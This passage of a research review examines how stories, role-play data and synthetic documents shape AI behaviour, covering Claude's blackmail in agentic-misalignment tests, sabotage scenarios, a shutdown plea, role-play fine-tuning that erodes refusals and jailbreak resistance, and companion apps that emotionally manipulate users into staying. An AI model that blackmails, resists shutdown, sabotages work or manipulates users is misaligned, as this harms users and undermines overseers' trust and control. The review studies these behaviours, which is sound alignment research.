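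The researchers now think the misbehavior came largely from a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools such as email to act on its own. Better safety examples reduced the misbehavior a lot, and so did changing what the model had learned from documents, even when the later training stayed the same. When they ran reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model, misbehavior fell slightly, though it should have risen if the rewards had been encouraging it.

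That last result rules out less than Kutasov and colleagues suggest. They used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it is decent evidence that the safety rewards didn't cause the blackmail. It is much weaker evidence about the tasks that teach a model to write code or pursue a goal persistently, which seem a likelier cause.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude reads the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and acts as it expects an AI in such a story to act. The prompt does resemble one, with an affair, a deadline and a secret that emerges just when it would be useful to the AI.

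To test this idea, they used another scenario, in which an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research. They gave the AI randomly chosen names, but Claude Sonnet 4 always played it. The model misbehaved significantly more often under other names than as "Claude", although the rate was still quite high for "Claude".

This fits the persona selection model, since the safety training seems to be tied partly to a character with a particular name. But the experiment doesn't show what the model falls back on when it stops acting as Claude. It could be a science fiction computer or a desperate office worker. The name effect may also matter for role-play, where users and companies routinely rename the model. A companion called Theo might behave less in line with Claude's safety training, though the researchers measured the effect in only one scenario.

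### Training on stories about good AIs

If a model behaves badly because it expects fictional AIs to behave badly, better stories might change that expectation. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on model-written text that resembles pretraining data.

The researchers showed a base model Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, followed by a note introducing a story by Claude about a superintelligent AI that lives up to the constitution. The base model then wrote the story. The researchers collected 14 million tokens of these stories, none written to be about blackmail. They trained a base model on the stories, then on a small, general set of chat transcripts so that it could hold a conversation. A comparison model was trained only on the chat transcripts. The model trained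 on the stories misbehaved significantly less in the blackmail test and others like it.

A second set contained about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) meant to show an AI with good "mental health". For example, an AI might admit that a user's complaint is partly right and calmly decline to take the blame for the rest. The narrator describes the AI's thoughts and feelings as well as its actions. Many of the stories are just about a difficult conversation.

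Kutasov and colleagues mixed these stories with documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts. The mixture reduced the rate of blackmail and similar misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Some of this improvement may have come from the extra text, because larger collections of constitution documents also led to less blackmail. With a large, well-made mixture that emphasized positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

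The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories matter. They suspect psychological health is important, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well. Stories may not be necessary. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced the same kind of misbehavior with synthetic documents that discuss a model's written principles.

Training on ordinary conversations can also greatly reduce misbehavior. In one dataset, users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average misbehavior from 22% to about 1%. This result can't be compared directly with those for the stories, because Kutasov and colleagues tested the advice on a finished assistant and the stories on a base model. Still, the advice required less text and was just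 as unrelated to blackmail as the stories were.

### What happened after reinforcement learning

To test whether later training would erase an improvement from stories, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning, and the other three had also trained on constitution documents. All four then went through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, reports that the versions that behaved better at the start continued to do so throughout.

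None of the four had trained on stories alone, so the lasting benefit may have come mainly from the other documents. The reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behavior. Long training on tasks that reward cheating might erode more of what a model learned earlier, and the researchers say their methods wouldn't necessarily prevent it from learning to cheat in that case.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. The stories don't fully explain these scores. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in less familiar situations much more often than its successor Opus 4.5. Anthropic didn't train later models on those scenarios, but it added documents and stories to their training and also improved their chat examples and reinforcement learning tasks.

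A model with a perfect score on this test can still fail in many other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling, and coaching whistleblowers. Few science fiction films show a computer coaching whistleblowers, so stories about rebellious machines are a less obvious explanation for these cases than for the blackmail.

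### Did evil-AI stories cause the blackmail?

When Anthropic announced its results on social media, it said it believed the blackmail originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In the technical post, it was a little more careful, writing that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction.

The experiments are better evidence that good stories about AI reduce blackmail by Claude than that bad stories caused it. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories but didn't remove the bad ones, and the good stories might have reduced the blackmail even if Claude had learned it from something else.

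The LessWrong essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* makes this criticism in detail. "Hyperstition" here means that writing about dangerous AI helps bring it about. The essay's author agrees that models learn from characters in their pretraining data but doubts that the important characters are AIs. In the comments, the author offers two other explanations for the same results. Claude may have learned from the many stories in which one human blackmails another, and taken the role of the disgruntled employee. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power, and it worked out that blackmail would help. In either case, a large number of positive stories could have overwhelmed the tendency to blackmail.

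A commenter defended Anthropic's reasoning, arguing that the stories changed the model's behavior even after ordinary post-training, so expectations from pretraining can survive it and are a plausible cause. The commenter also pointed out that ethical advice could work better than good stories even if bad stories had started the problem, because the best fix doesn't have to reverse the cause.

That is a good argument for pretraining as the source, but not for science fiction in particular. The same commenter conceded that Anthropic hadn't proved that stories about bad AIs were responsible, and suspected that the contrived scenario also had a big effect. The scenario contained several details that only made sense if somebody was going to commit blackmail.

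Some earlier evidence suggests that stories about people also affect how assistants act. *Story Imprinting*, a 2026 study of how fictional characters influence assistants, notes that one of the passages that most influenced the shutdown plea Roger Grosse's team traced was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. A model could apparently draw on descriptions of a human's fear of death when writing about an AI that fears being shut down.

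The dispute is partly about responsibility. The essay's author worries that blaming fiction pressures novelists and critics of AI to keep quiet, even though the companies chose to train on their work. The author also argues that a very capable AI wouldn't need a story to discover that power is useful, so better fiction might improve today's assistants but make little difference to a future system.

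### Removing and adding text about AI

The clearest test would be to train Claude twice from scratch, once without stories about evil AIs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did something similar with much smaller models. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality material.

One model was trained on data filtered to remove general discussion of AI and unflattering mentions of other intelligent nonhumans. The filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, which was replaced with more of the remaining text. Other models were trained on all the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AIs behaved well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training data and included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots.

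Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. A model that answered at random would choose the bad action half the time.

| Text about AI in training | Bad choices before post-training | Bad choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
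| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added only at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good AIs added only at the end | 1% | 9% |

The researchers also told the post-trained models that they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants, which slightly lowered the numbers in the last column.

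Removing text about AI reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%, measured before post-training. This is the most direct evidence that what people write about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter also removed safety research and technology news, so the fiction might have contributed only a little.

Adding documents about good AIs helped much more than removing text did. It cut bad choices from 40% to 6% even on questions about situations the documents hadn't covered. Documents about bad AIs made no difference on those questions when the researchers spread them throughout training.

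Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained throughout on documents about bad AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. Yet when the same kind of document appeared only in the last billion tokens, the rate of bad choices was 43%, still higher than with ordinary text. The researchers could afford only one training run for each model, so some of these differences may be chance. If they are real, the effect of dark stories depends on when they appear in training, and including them early in pretraining might even be useful.

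Good documents, on the other hand, worked about as well when added only at the end of pretraining as when included throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that timing mattered more in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short comments into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents, each written in the first person as the future assistant's response to the preceding text, following a constitution. A model with 3 billion parameters later made better choices in moral dilemmas if the comments appeared from the start of pretraining, but not if they appeared only near the end.

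The two studies used different tests. The comments were also written in the assistant's own voice, while the documents by Tice and colleagues described AIs from the outside. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Minder and colleagues also found that late training was enough for resisting jailbreaks.

Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions, a very different task from Claude reading a company's email. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that Tice and colleagues didn't test leading models, reasoning training, or realistic agent tasks.

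### Weak results from purpose-written fiction

Some people have written fiction to improve AI. Aaron's *Hyperstition progress report* offered researchers 500 novel-length retellings of popular public-domain plots with a good AI added. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a harmless AI assistant who supports him throughout the story.

A later project avoided AI characters because AIs have a bad reputation in fiction. *Special persona training hyperstition progress report 2* describes 40,000 stories about angelic beings who are always good to humans. Each story is around ten thousand words long, and the settings range from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. A developer could train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings.

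Tice and colleagues tried both approaches in the late stage of pretraining, using 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction with good AIs added and 346 million tokens of stories about an invented virtuous being. Neither worked nearly as well as the synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The model trained on stories about the invented being made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model when the researchers told it that it was such a being. But they had also removed most text about AI from its training data, which could account for some of the improvement.

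The angel project's report describes the results as mildly positive, but its author became more pessimistic about using fiction to teach character, because dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than stories about them.

These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's success using only 14 million tokens of stories. One likely reason for the difference is that the rewritten classics, which averaged about 170,000 tokens each, devoted much of their length to scenery, plot and other characters. The stories in Anthropic's second set averaged 2,500 tokens and focused on what the AI was thinking. Tice and colleagues also suspect that their models were too small to apply lessons from everyday fiction to a high-stakes dilemma. Claude is probably much larger, and the effects of Anthropic's stories about ordinary conversations did carry over to the blackmail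 test.

Fan fiction is more like the rewritten classics. Its writers want to entertain other fans, so they rarely explain how a character ought to make decisions. If the same pattern holds, a large amount of fan fiction might change an assistant's behavior less than a small set of stories written for that purpose.

### From fictional machines to fictional people

The experiments so far mostly tested dramatic choices about things like deception, power and shutdown. Tice and colleagues also gave their models personality tests. Training on documents about good AIs lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but barely changed broad traits such as agreeableness and extraversion. Stories about AI may therefore be a poor guide to whether an assistant becomes flirtatious or clingy.

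*Story Imprinting* (2026) is closer to fan fiction and romance because its stories contain only human characters. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for help. In 100 of these stories, the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful.

GPT-4.1 then did the same to users. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. When one rude user asked about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, a model trained on such stories recommended bypassing it. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

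Assistants can also pick up attitudes that no character states. In another set of stories, the helper gives good advice about spreadsheets while the narrator hints at the helper's boredom or pleasure through body language. The researchers fine-tuned an open model, Kimi-K2.6, on these stories and offered it a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time if the helpers in the stories seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, and 16% if they seemed to dislike them. Fan fiction is full of body language, such as a clenched jaw, that contradicts what a character has just said.

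Some characters influenced the assistant much more than others did. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories about two kinds of helper, each with an odd habit. For instance, when told not to do something, polite and useful helpers began talking about bees, and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers swapped the habits to check that neither was easier to learn. The assistant showed the polite helpers' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive helpers' about 10%. When instructed to be dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive helpers' habit instead.

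In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs didn't influence the assistant significantly more than stories about humans did. Whether a character was an AI seemed to matter less than whether the character was polite and useful. This makes it more plausible that Claude learned blackmail from human characters.

The stories in this study were very unlike published fiction. Other models wrote them, and each was around 500 to 1,000 words long with no real plot. In most experiments, the model also learned to write the stories as an assistant answering a request, which may have helped the characters' habits spread to its other replies. When the researchers instead trained a base model on stories mixed with a lot of other text, as in pretraining, the effect was substantially weaker. Fan fiction is also heavily diluted in a large training run, so its effect on an assistant could be weak for the same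 reason.

If the pattern does hold for romance, a sneering duke may influence a general assistant less than a charming doctor who listens well, gives sound advice and gradually persuades his lover to stop seeing her friends, because the assistant has more in common with the doctor. If a companion app instructed the model to be jealous and possessive, characters with those traits would be the closest match and could have the most influence. Nobody has yet tested either prediction on published romance or fan fiction.

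## What role-play fine-tuning does to refusals and other limits

Fine-tuning a model to play a character often makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. In the largest test, a small Llama model refused 98% of them before it was trained to play a character and 75% on average afterwards, and versions trained to play some villains refused far fewer. Fine-tuning on almost any chat data would probably cause part of this drop, but one company's role-play data made its models more resistant to pressure. Most of these experiments used model-written dialogue for film or game characters, and none used fan fiction or real companion chats.

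### Why role-play data seldom contains a refusal

A good role-play partner accepts what the other person has established. If one player writes that the bridge is on fire, the next shouldn't reply that there is no bridge. Fine-tuning on such dialogue rewards a model for playing along and gives it few examples in which the right reply is to decline.

Developers may also delete the refusals that do occur. *RoleLLM* (2023) introduced RoleBench, a dataset for training and testing role-play that covers 95 English-speaking characters and five Chinese ones. The paper reports removing every reply in which the model declined to answer or revealed that it was an AI, for instance by beginning "As a language model". This filtering is sensible if the aim is a convincing character, but it leaves no examples of a character refusing a request in the training data.

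Some role-play training does include refusals, but they are based on the limits of a character's knowledge. *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (2024) tests whether characters reject questions they couldn't know the answer to, as a Roman general should if someone asks about smartphones. A character trained this way might decline a dangerous chemistry question because he knows no chemistry, but a character who is a chemist would not have that reason to refuse.

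Accepting a premise can loosen a model's limits slightly even without fine-tuning. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi had models play pairs such as a school principal and a teacher, in which one character made an unsafe request of the other. All six models complied more often, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points, when the request came from the higher-status character. GPT-4.1, for example, complied with 9.8% of requests from a superior and 6.1% from a subordinate.

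### Ninety-five characters

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct separately on each of RoleBench's 95 English-speaking characters, then gave each of the 95 resulting models 520 harmful requests. The average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. The role-play score, which measures how closely replies overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.62 to 27.32.

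The researchers then looked more closely at ten characters. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The models trained as Stephen Hawking and a Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%.

These figures probably overstate the danger a little, because an answer counted as a refusal only if GPT-4o judged that it explicitly rejected the question. In one example, a user asks what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink. The original model warns that it could kill her, while the Gaston model laughs and boasts that "no one drinks like Gaston!" That is a terrible answer, but it gives no help to someone who wants to poison a person. A low refusal rate may therefore include both dangerous instructions and bad jokes, and models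 playing villains presumably make more of the jokes.

It also matters whether the models were in character during the tests. Zhao and colleagues don't state whether they gave the fine-tuned models a character description along with the harmful requests. The starting score of 98.46% is the same as their score for the plain model, so it seems to have been measured out of character. But they label their sample replies as role-playing, and many are clearly in the character's voice.

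Either way, each of these models had learned to play a single character. Even without a description, the one trained on Gaston would probably answer as Gaston. The result is good evidence about products built around one character, but weaker evidence about general assistants such as Qwen3, whose developers mix role-play with coding, mathematics and other data. To find out what role-play does to an assistant, researchers would need to fine-tune on such a mixture with and without the role-play, then test both versions in and out of character.

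### How much of the loss comes from role-play

Fine-tuning on harmless text unrelated to role-play can weaken refusals too. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned seven chat models on 1,600 examples from each of several ordinary datasets. Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points, and programming instructions raised it by 15. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly made little difference.

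The average drop of nearly 24 points across the 95 characters is about the same as the drop from fine-tuning on Alpaca. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and counted different things, but it suggests that the average drop may have little to do with role-play. Zhao and colleagues didn't fine-tune a comparison model on a similar amount of ordinary text, which would have settled the question.

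The gap between characters is harder to explain this way. The Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine models share a source dataset and a training method, yet their refusal rates differ by 70 points. So the choice of character seems to affect refusals a great deal, even if role-play in general doesn't.

We also can't assume that any particular kind of data is safe to train on. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the same school mathematics problems substantially weakened safety in two small models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which kept its refusals in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. Differences in training may explain the disagreement.

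The models that stopped refusing could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate the two kinds of request in each original model, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in all of them. Just before the answer began, the separation between the two kinds had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models that had lost refusals, and 87% in those that had kept them. None of the fine-tuning datasets was role-play. If role-play has the same effect, a developer would only need to repair the link between recognizing harm and declining, without teaching the model again what is harmful.

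### How SaRFT works

Zhao and colleagues propose Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT), which finds the training replies most likely to weaken refusals and limits how far they can change the model.

To find them, the researchers use the original model in three ways. They run it with no instructions, with the character's profile, and with the profile plus instructions to behave unsafely. They then calculate two scores for every reply in the training data:

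role score = log [p(reply | profile) ÷ p(reply | no instructions)]

unsafe score = log [p(reply | profile and unsafe instructions) ÷ p(reply | no instructions)]

All three probabilities also depend on the user's request. A reply counts as harmful if its unsafe score is larger than its role score. Suppose Gaston's profile makes a boastful reply 20 times as likely as it was with no instructions, and adding the unsafe instructions makes it 50 times as likely as it was with no instructions. With natural logarithms, the role score is 3.0 and the unsafe score is 3.9, so SaRFT marks the reply as harmful. Both fractions have the same denominator, so SaRFT marks a reply as harmful whenever adding the unsafe instructions makes it more likely than it is with the profile alone.

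SaRFT marked 41% of Gaston's training replies and 20% of Hawking's as "harmful", though a marked reply need not contain anything dangerous. Gaston's marked replies tended to be more abrasive and exaggerated than his others, while Hawking's were less recognizable as him.

The marked replies stay in the training data. SaRFT trains on everything as usual but adds a penalty:

total loss = prediction loss on all replies + λ × drift penalty on marked replies

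The drift penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities for each next token differ from the original model's. The model can still learn Gaston's voice from a marked reply, but the penalty discourages it from moving far from what it would originally have said.

The researchers chose λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, separately for each character. When they fine-tuned all of Llama's weights, λ was 1 for Freddy Krueger and 0 for four of the ten characters, including Hawking. Setting λ to 0 removes the penalty, so SaRFT was ordinary fine-tuning for those four.

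This table gives average refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests, across the ten characters:

| Model | Original | After ordinary role-play fine-tuning | After SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 95.06% | 72.97% | 87.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.31% | 81.31% | 91.98% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.10% | 91.44% | 95.15% |

SaRFT recovered at least half of the lost refusals in each model, and role-play scores stayed about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama's resistance to jailbreaks recovered less well. It had fallen from 78.8% to 46.1%, and SaRFT raised it to 62.5%.

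The penalty seems to account for most of SaRFT's effect on refusals. When the researchers applied it to the same number of randomly chosen replies, Llama's refusal rate was 82.86%, only about four points lower than with SaRFT's selection. The selection also improved the role-play score, which was 26.91 with it and 25.64 with random replies.

A developer can also preserve more refusals by changing less of the model. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, ordinary role-play fine-tuning reduced Llama's refusal rate only to 83.32%. SaRFT raised it to 93.55%, close to the original.

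### Characters that hold their ground

Kuaishou's game laboratory got a very different result with its own role-play data. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* describes 25 characters, about half from a novel and half invented for the same world, and ten kinds of simulated player. Before a player's turn, the developers sometimes inserted a hidden instruction telling the model simulating the player, for example, to change the subject, make typing errors, ask about something from earlier, or try to make the character break its rules. Claude, playing the character, then had to respond.

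After fine-tuning on these dialogues, Qwen3-8B's score for handling adversarial players rose from 42.49 to 73.51 out of 100. Its score for avoiding political topics rose from 81.95 to 97.74, and its score for refusing sexual requests from 95.20 to 97.87.

The adversarial score measures whether the model keeps to its character and rules of conduct when a player tries to talk it out of them. It isn't a refusal rate like the one for the 95 characters. The developers tested the model with character descriptions in place, so a model playing a wizard, for example, scores well if it stays in character under pressure. The sexual requests are closer to an ordinary refusal test, but the original model already refused nearly all of them, so the gain could only be small.

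Still, the difference in the data probably matters. Refusals were deleted from RoleBench, while Kuaishou created situations that called for them and had a well-behaved assistant demonstrate how to respond. Kuaishou didn't train a version without the adversarial players, so some of the improvement may have come from Claude's general caution, which would appear in the other dialogues too.

The model got worse at other skills in the process. On a test of using software tools, its overall score fell from 24.83 to 12.53, and it almost completely lost the ability to make several tool calls at once. Its score for recognizing when none of the available tools was suitable fell from about 80 to 9, even though it had become better at declining a player's bad suggestions.

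### Recovering the lost skills

Kuaishou solved this with self-distillation, in which one version of a model teaches another. After fine-tuning, the developers used reinforcement learning to correct the role-play model's formatting, length and repetition. They then used that model as the teacher and the original Qwen3-8B as the student.

In the first stage, the student writes its own replies to role-play prompts, and each token earns a reward:

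reward = log p(token | teacher) − log p(token | student)

If the student gave a token a 20% chance and the teacher would have given it 1%, the reward is −3.0, and training makes that token less likely. Where the two agree, the reward is close to zero and training changes almost nothing. The student therefore picks up the teacher's style while keeping most of its own habits.

After this stage, the tool-use score was back at 24.83 and the adversarial score had risen further, to 78.50. The student was the original model, which had never lost these skills, so the developers had found a gentler way to teach role-play rather than a way to restore lost skills.

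The first stage was too weak to teach the student facts about the fictional world. The student rarely wrote the relevant names and events by itself, so the teacher rarely had anything to reward, and the student scored only 9.52 on questions about the setting. A second stage used only examples about the setting and trained the student directly to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. This raised the score to 32.86 and left the tool-use and adversarial scores almost unchanged.

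Like SaRFT, this method changes the model little except where the role requires it. Both results suggest that a developer can add role-play without losing much else, at least in models of this size.

### Leaving character and keeping to a limit

Besides refusing harmful requests, a model may need to break character, for example when a user in the middle of a vampire romance writes that she wants to hurt herself and means it. Common ways of training and testing role-play discourage this. RoleBench has no replies in which the model admits to being an AI. *RMTBench* (2025) tests whether a model maintains its character by having a judge check whether its replies reveal that an AI is speaking, and it checks safety separately. A model that dropped the role to help the user would pass the safety check but score lower on maintaining character, so a developer who trained only for good acting would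 be training the model not to help in this way.

Kuaishou's adversarial score has a similar weakness, because it rewards the model for resisting attempts to end the role-play. None of these tests measures whether a model can tell a player who writes "stop pretending" to manipulate it from one who writes it out of fear.

Keeping to a content limit partly depends on memory. If a user asks at the start for no violence towards animals, the model still has to follow that request forty messages later, when the story reaches a wolf hunt. Kuaishou's first training dialogues were all 15 turns long, and the model trained on them got noticeably worse after about ten turns. The developers fixed much of this by using dialogues of 5 to 25 turns. They also tested the model's recall of facts from early in a conversation, such as the player's nickname. Developers could test a user's limits the same way, though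 keeping to a limit also requires the model to avoid events that the story seems to lead to.

*RoleFUZZER* (2026) has a better format for testing limits. Its judge rates whether the model kept to, partly departed from or clearly broke each principle attached to a role, such as confidentiality for a counselor. A developer could add "leave the story if the user seems to be in danger" as a principle, and a convincing performance wouldn't make up for breaking it.

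### AI Dungeon's scraped adventures

The game AI Dungeon is an early example of a model introducing material that users hadn't asked for. Its first widely used version, in 2019, ran on OpenAI's GPT-2, fine-tuned on adventures scraped from a website where amateurs post interactive stories. Some of those stories were violent or sexual. Its developer, Latitude, later moved the game to the more capable GPT-3.

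Players of AI Dungeon reported that the narrator sometimes turned an ordinary quest violent or sexual without prompting. In 2021, after it emerged that the game was producing sexual stories involving children, its developer, Latitude, added a filter. The filter also blocked innocent text and angered many players.

The scraped adventures are a plausible cause of the unprompted scenes. A model trained on stories in which taverns lead to seductions will tend to continue a tavern scene that way. But the pretraining data for GPT-2 and GPT-3 also included a lot of explicit text, and players' own earlier messages pushed some stories in that direction. Nobody published a comparison with the same models before fine-tuning. These were base models that hadn't been trained to refuse, so the fine-tuning can't have removed their refusals. Unwanted advances by today's companion characters are even harder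 to trace to training text, because reward training and product design may also contribute.

### Villains who are too nice

Safety training may also make models bad at playing unpleasant people. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to play 800 characters, mostly from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model scored each performance, starting from 5, subtracting points for anything out of character and adding a small bonus for longer dialogues.

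Models averaged 3.21 when playing moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In one scene, two scheming fantasy rulers are supposed to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats, while GLM-4.6, which played villains best in the test, wrote a tense exchange of smiles and hints.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. That's plausible, but they compared finished models without changing how any of them was trained, and their results fit the explanation only loosely. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 were the worst at playing villains, placing below every Claude model, although the researchers single out Claude for its strong safety training. Characters described as loyal also lost at least as many points as manipulative ones, though safety training has little reason to discourage loyalty.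 The largest drop came at the egoists, who are selfish but don't necessarily want to hurt anyone. Training a model to be helpful might explain that better than training it to refuse.

Models also tend to put ordinary ethics ahead of a character's values. In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models dilemmas in which the two conflicted. For example, a trade compliance officer might have to decide whether to report a small violation when doing so would delay an urgent shipment. Twelve of the models chose the role's values less than half the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose them in 13% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 59%.

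The researchers then successfully fine-tuned two small models to side with the role more often. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning changed little. The researchers didn't check whether the models still refused harmful requests, a serious omission given what happened to Gaston.

### Training a safe character into the model

Learning to play a decent person might strengthen a model's refusals, if learning to play Freddy Krueger weakens them. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*. They had a large Qwen model invent a kind, honest and competent character, then answer about 600 questions from personality and values questionnaires as that person. They chose questionnaires because answers vary from person to person and so reveal who is speaking. The Qwen model also turned the questions into everyday situations, such as a newcomer's first invitation from a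 neighbor, and wrote in-character refusals of 240 harmful requests.

The researchers fine-tuned small models on the answers without mentioning the character. Under the persona formula, this should raise the starting probability of a decent speaker. A comparison set had the same number of refusals, written without the character. The rest of that set was ordinary conversations.

Training on the character usually made base models less likely to comply with harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 15.3% of harmful requests and jailbreaks after the comparison training, and 8.7% after the character training. Under a stronger attack, the rates were 42.6% and 16.5%. Qwen2.5-3B did not improve on the ordinary tests, but it improved substantially under the stronger attack.

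The results were much less encouraging for models that were already assistants. The stronger attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 22.5% of the time before any extra training, 17.2% after the comparison training and 28.6% after training on the safe character. Qwen3-4B-Instruct did slightly better with the character under that attack, but worse than the comparison version on ordinary jailbreaks. Adding a new character may interfere with the one an assistant already has.

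The new character's goodness may not have caused the gains in base models. Questionnaire answers and social situations differ from ordinary chat in subject and style, which could also explain the gains. Repeating the experiment with a grumpy or indifferent character would help separate these explanations. The method may suit general assistants better than role-play products, since a model trained to be kind by default could play villains even less well.

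## Where flattery, attachment and pressure to stay come from

A chatbot that begs its user not to leave may have learned to do so from romances in its training text or from a reward for keeping people talking, or it may be following instructions from the company that runs it. The experimental evidence is strongest for rewards. A model trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings began manipulating users within a few rounds, although nobody had given it companion dialogue to copy. Fine-tuning on warm replies can also make a model more sycophantic, even without a reward for approval. The cause is harder to identify in commercial companion apps, because outsiders can read the replies but not the training data, rewards or instructions.

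*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists training data, badly chosen training objectives and commercial incentives among the possible causes of harmful companion behavior. It presents these as hypotheses for others to test.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps often try to stop people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play the user on six apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers judged the reply. Together, five apps answered 374 of 1,000 farewells with emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, answered none of its 200 farewells that way.

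The researchers then tried five of the tactics on people. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or a manipulative one taken from the apps, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards |
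|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 |
| Cliffhanger | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 |
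| Plain farewell | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.)

People stayed for an average of 98 seconds after the cliffhanger and 16 seconds after the plain farewell. Curiosity explained much of the cliffhanger's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, 75% of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, including one who told a pleading Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

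The cliffhanger also did little damage to the app's reputation. When another 1,137 people read the replies, those who saw the neglect or restraint message were much more inclined to stop using such an app than those who saw a neutral one, but those who saw the cliffhanger were not.

In three sets of real chatbot conversations, only 12% to 23% included a farewell, though the share was over half among some of the longest conversations. The rates for the apps also come from short chats with a simulated user, and on three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters, whose descriptions may have included instructions to be clingy.

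Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way, but it doesn't show why the others do, because it has a different business model and may also use a different language model, training data and instructions. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulation comes from optimization, prompting or fine-tuning.

### Replika's unwanted advances

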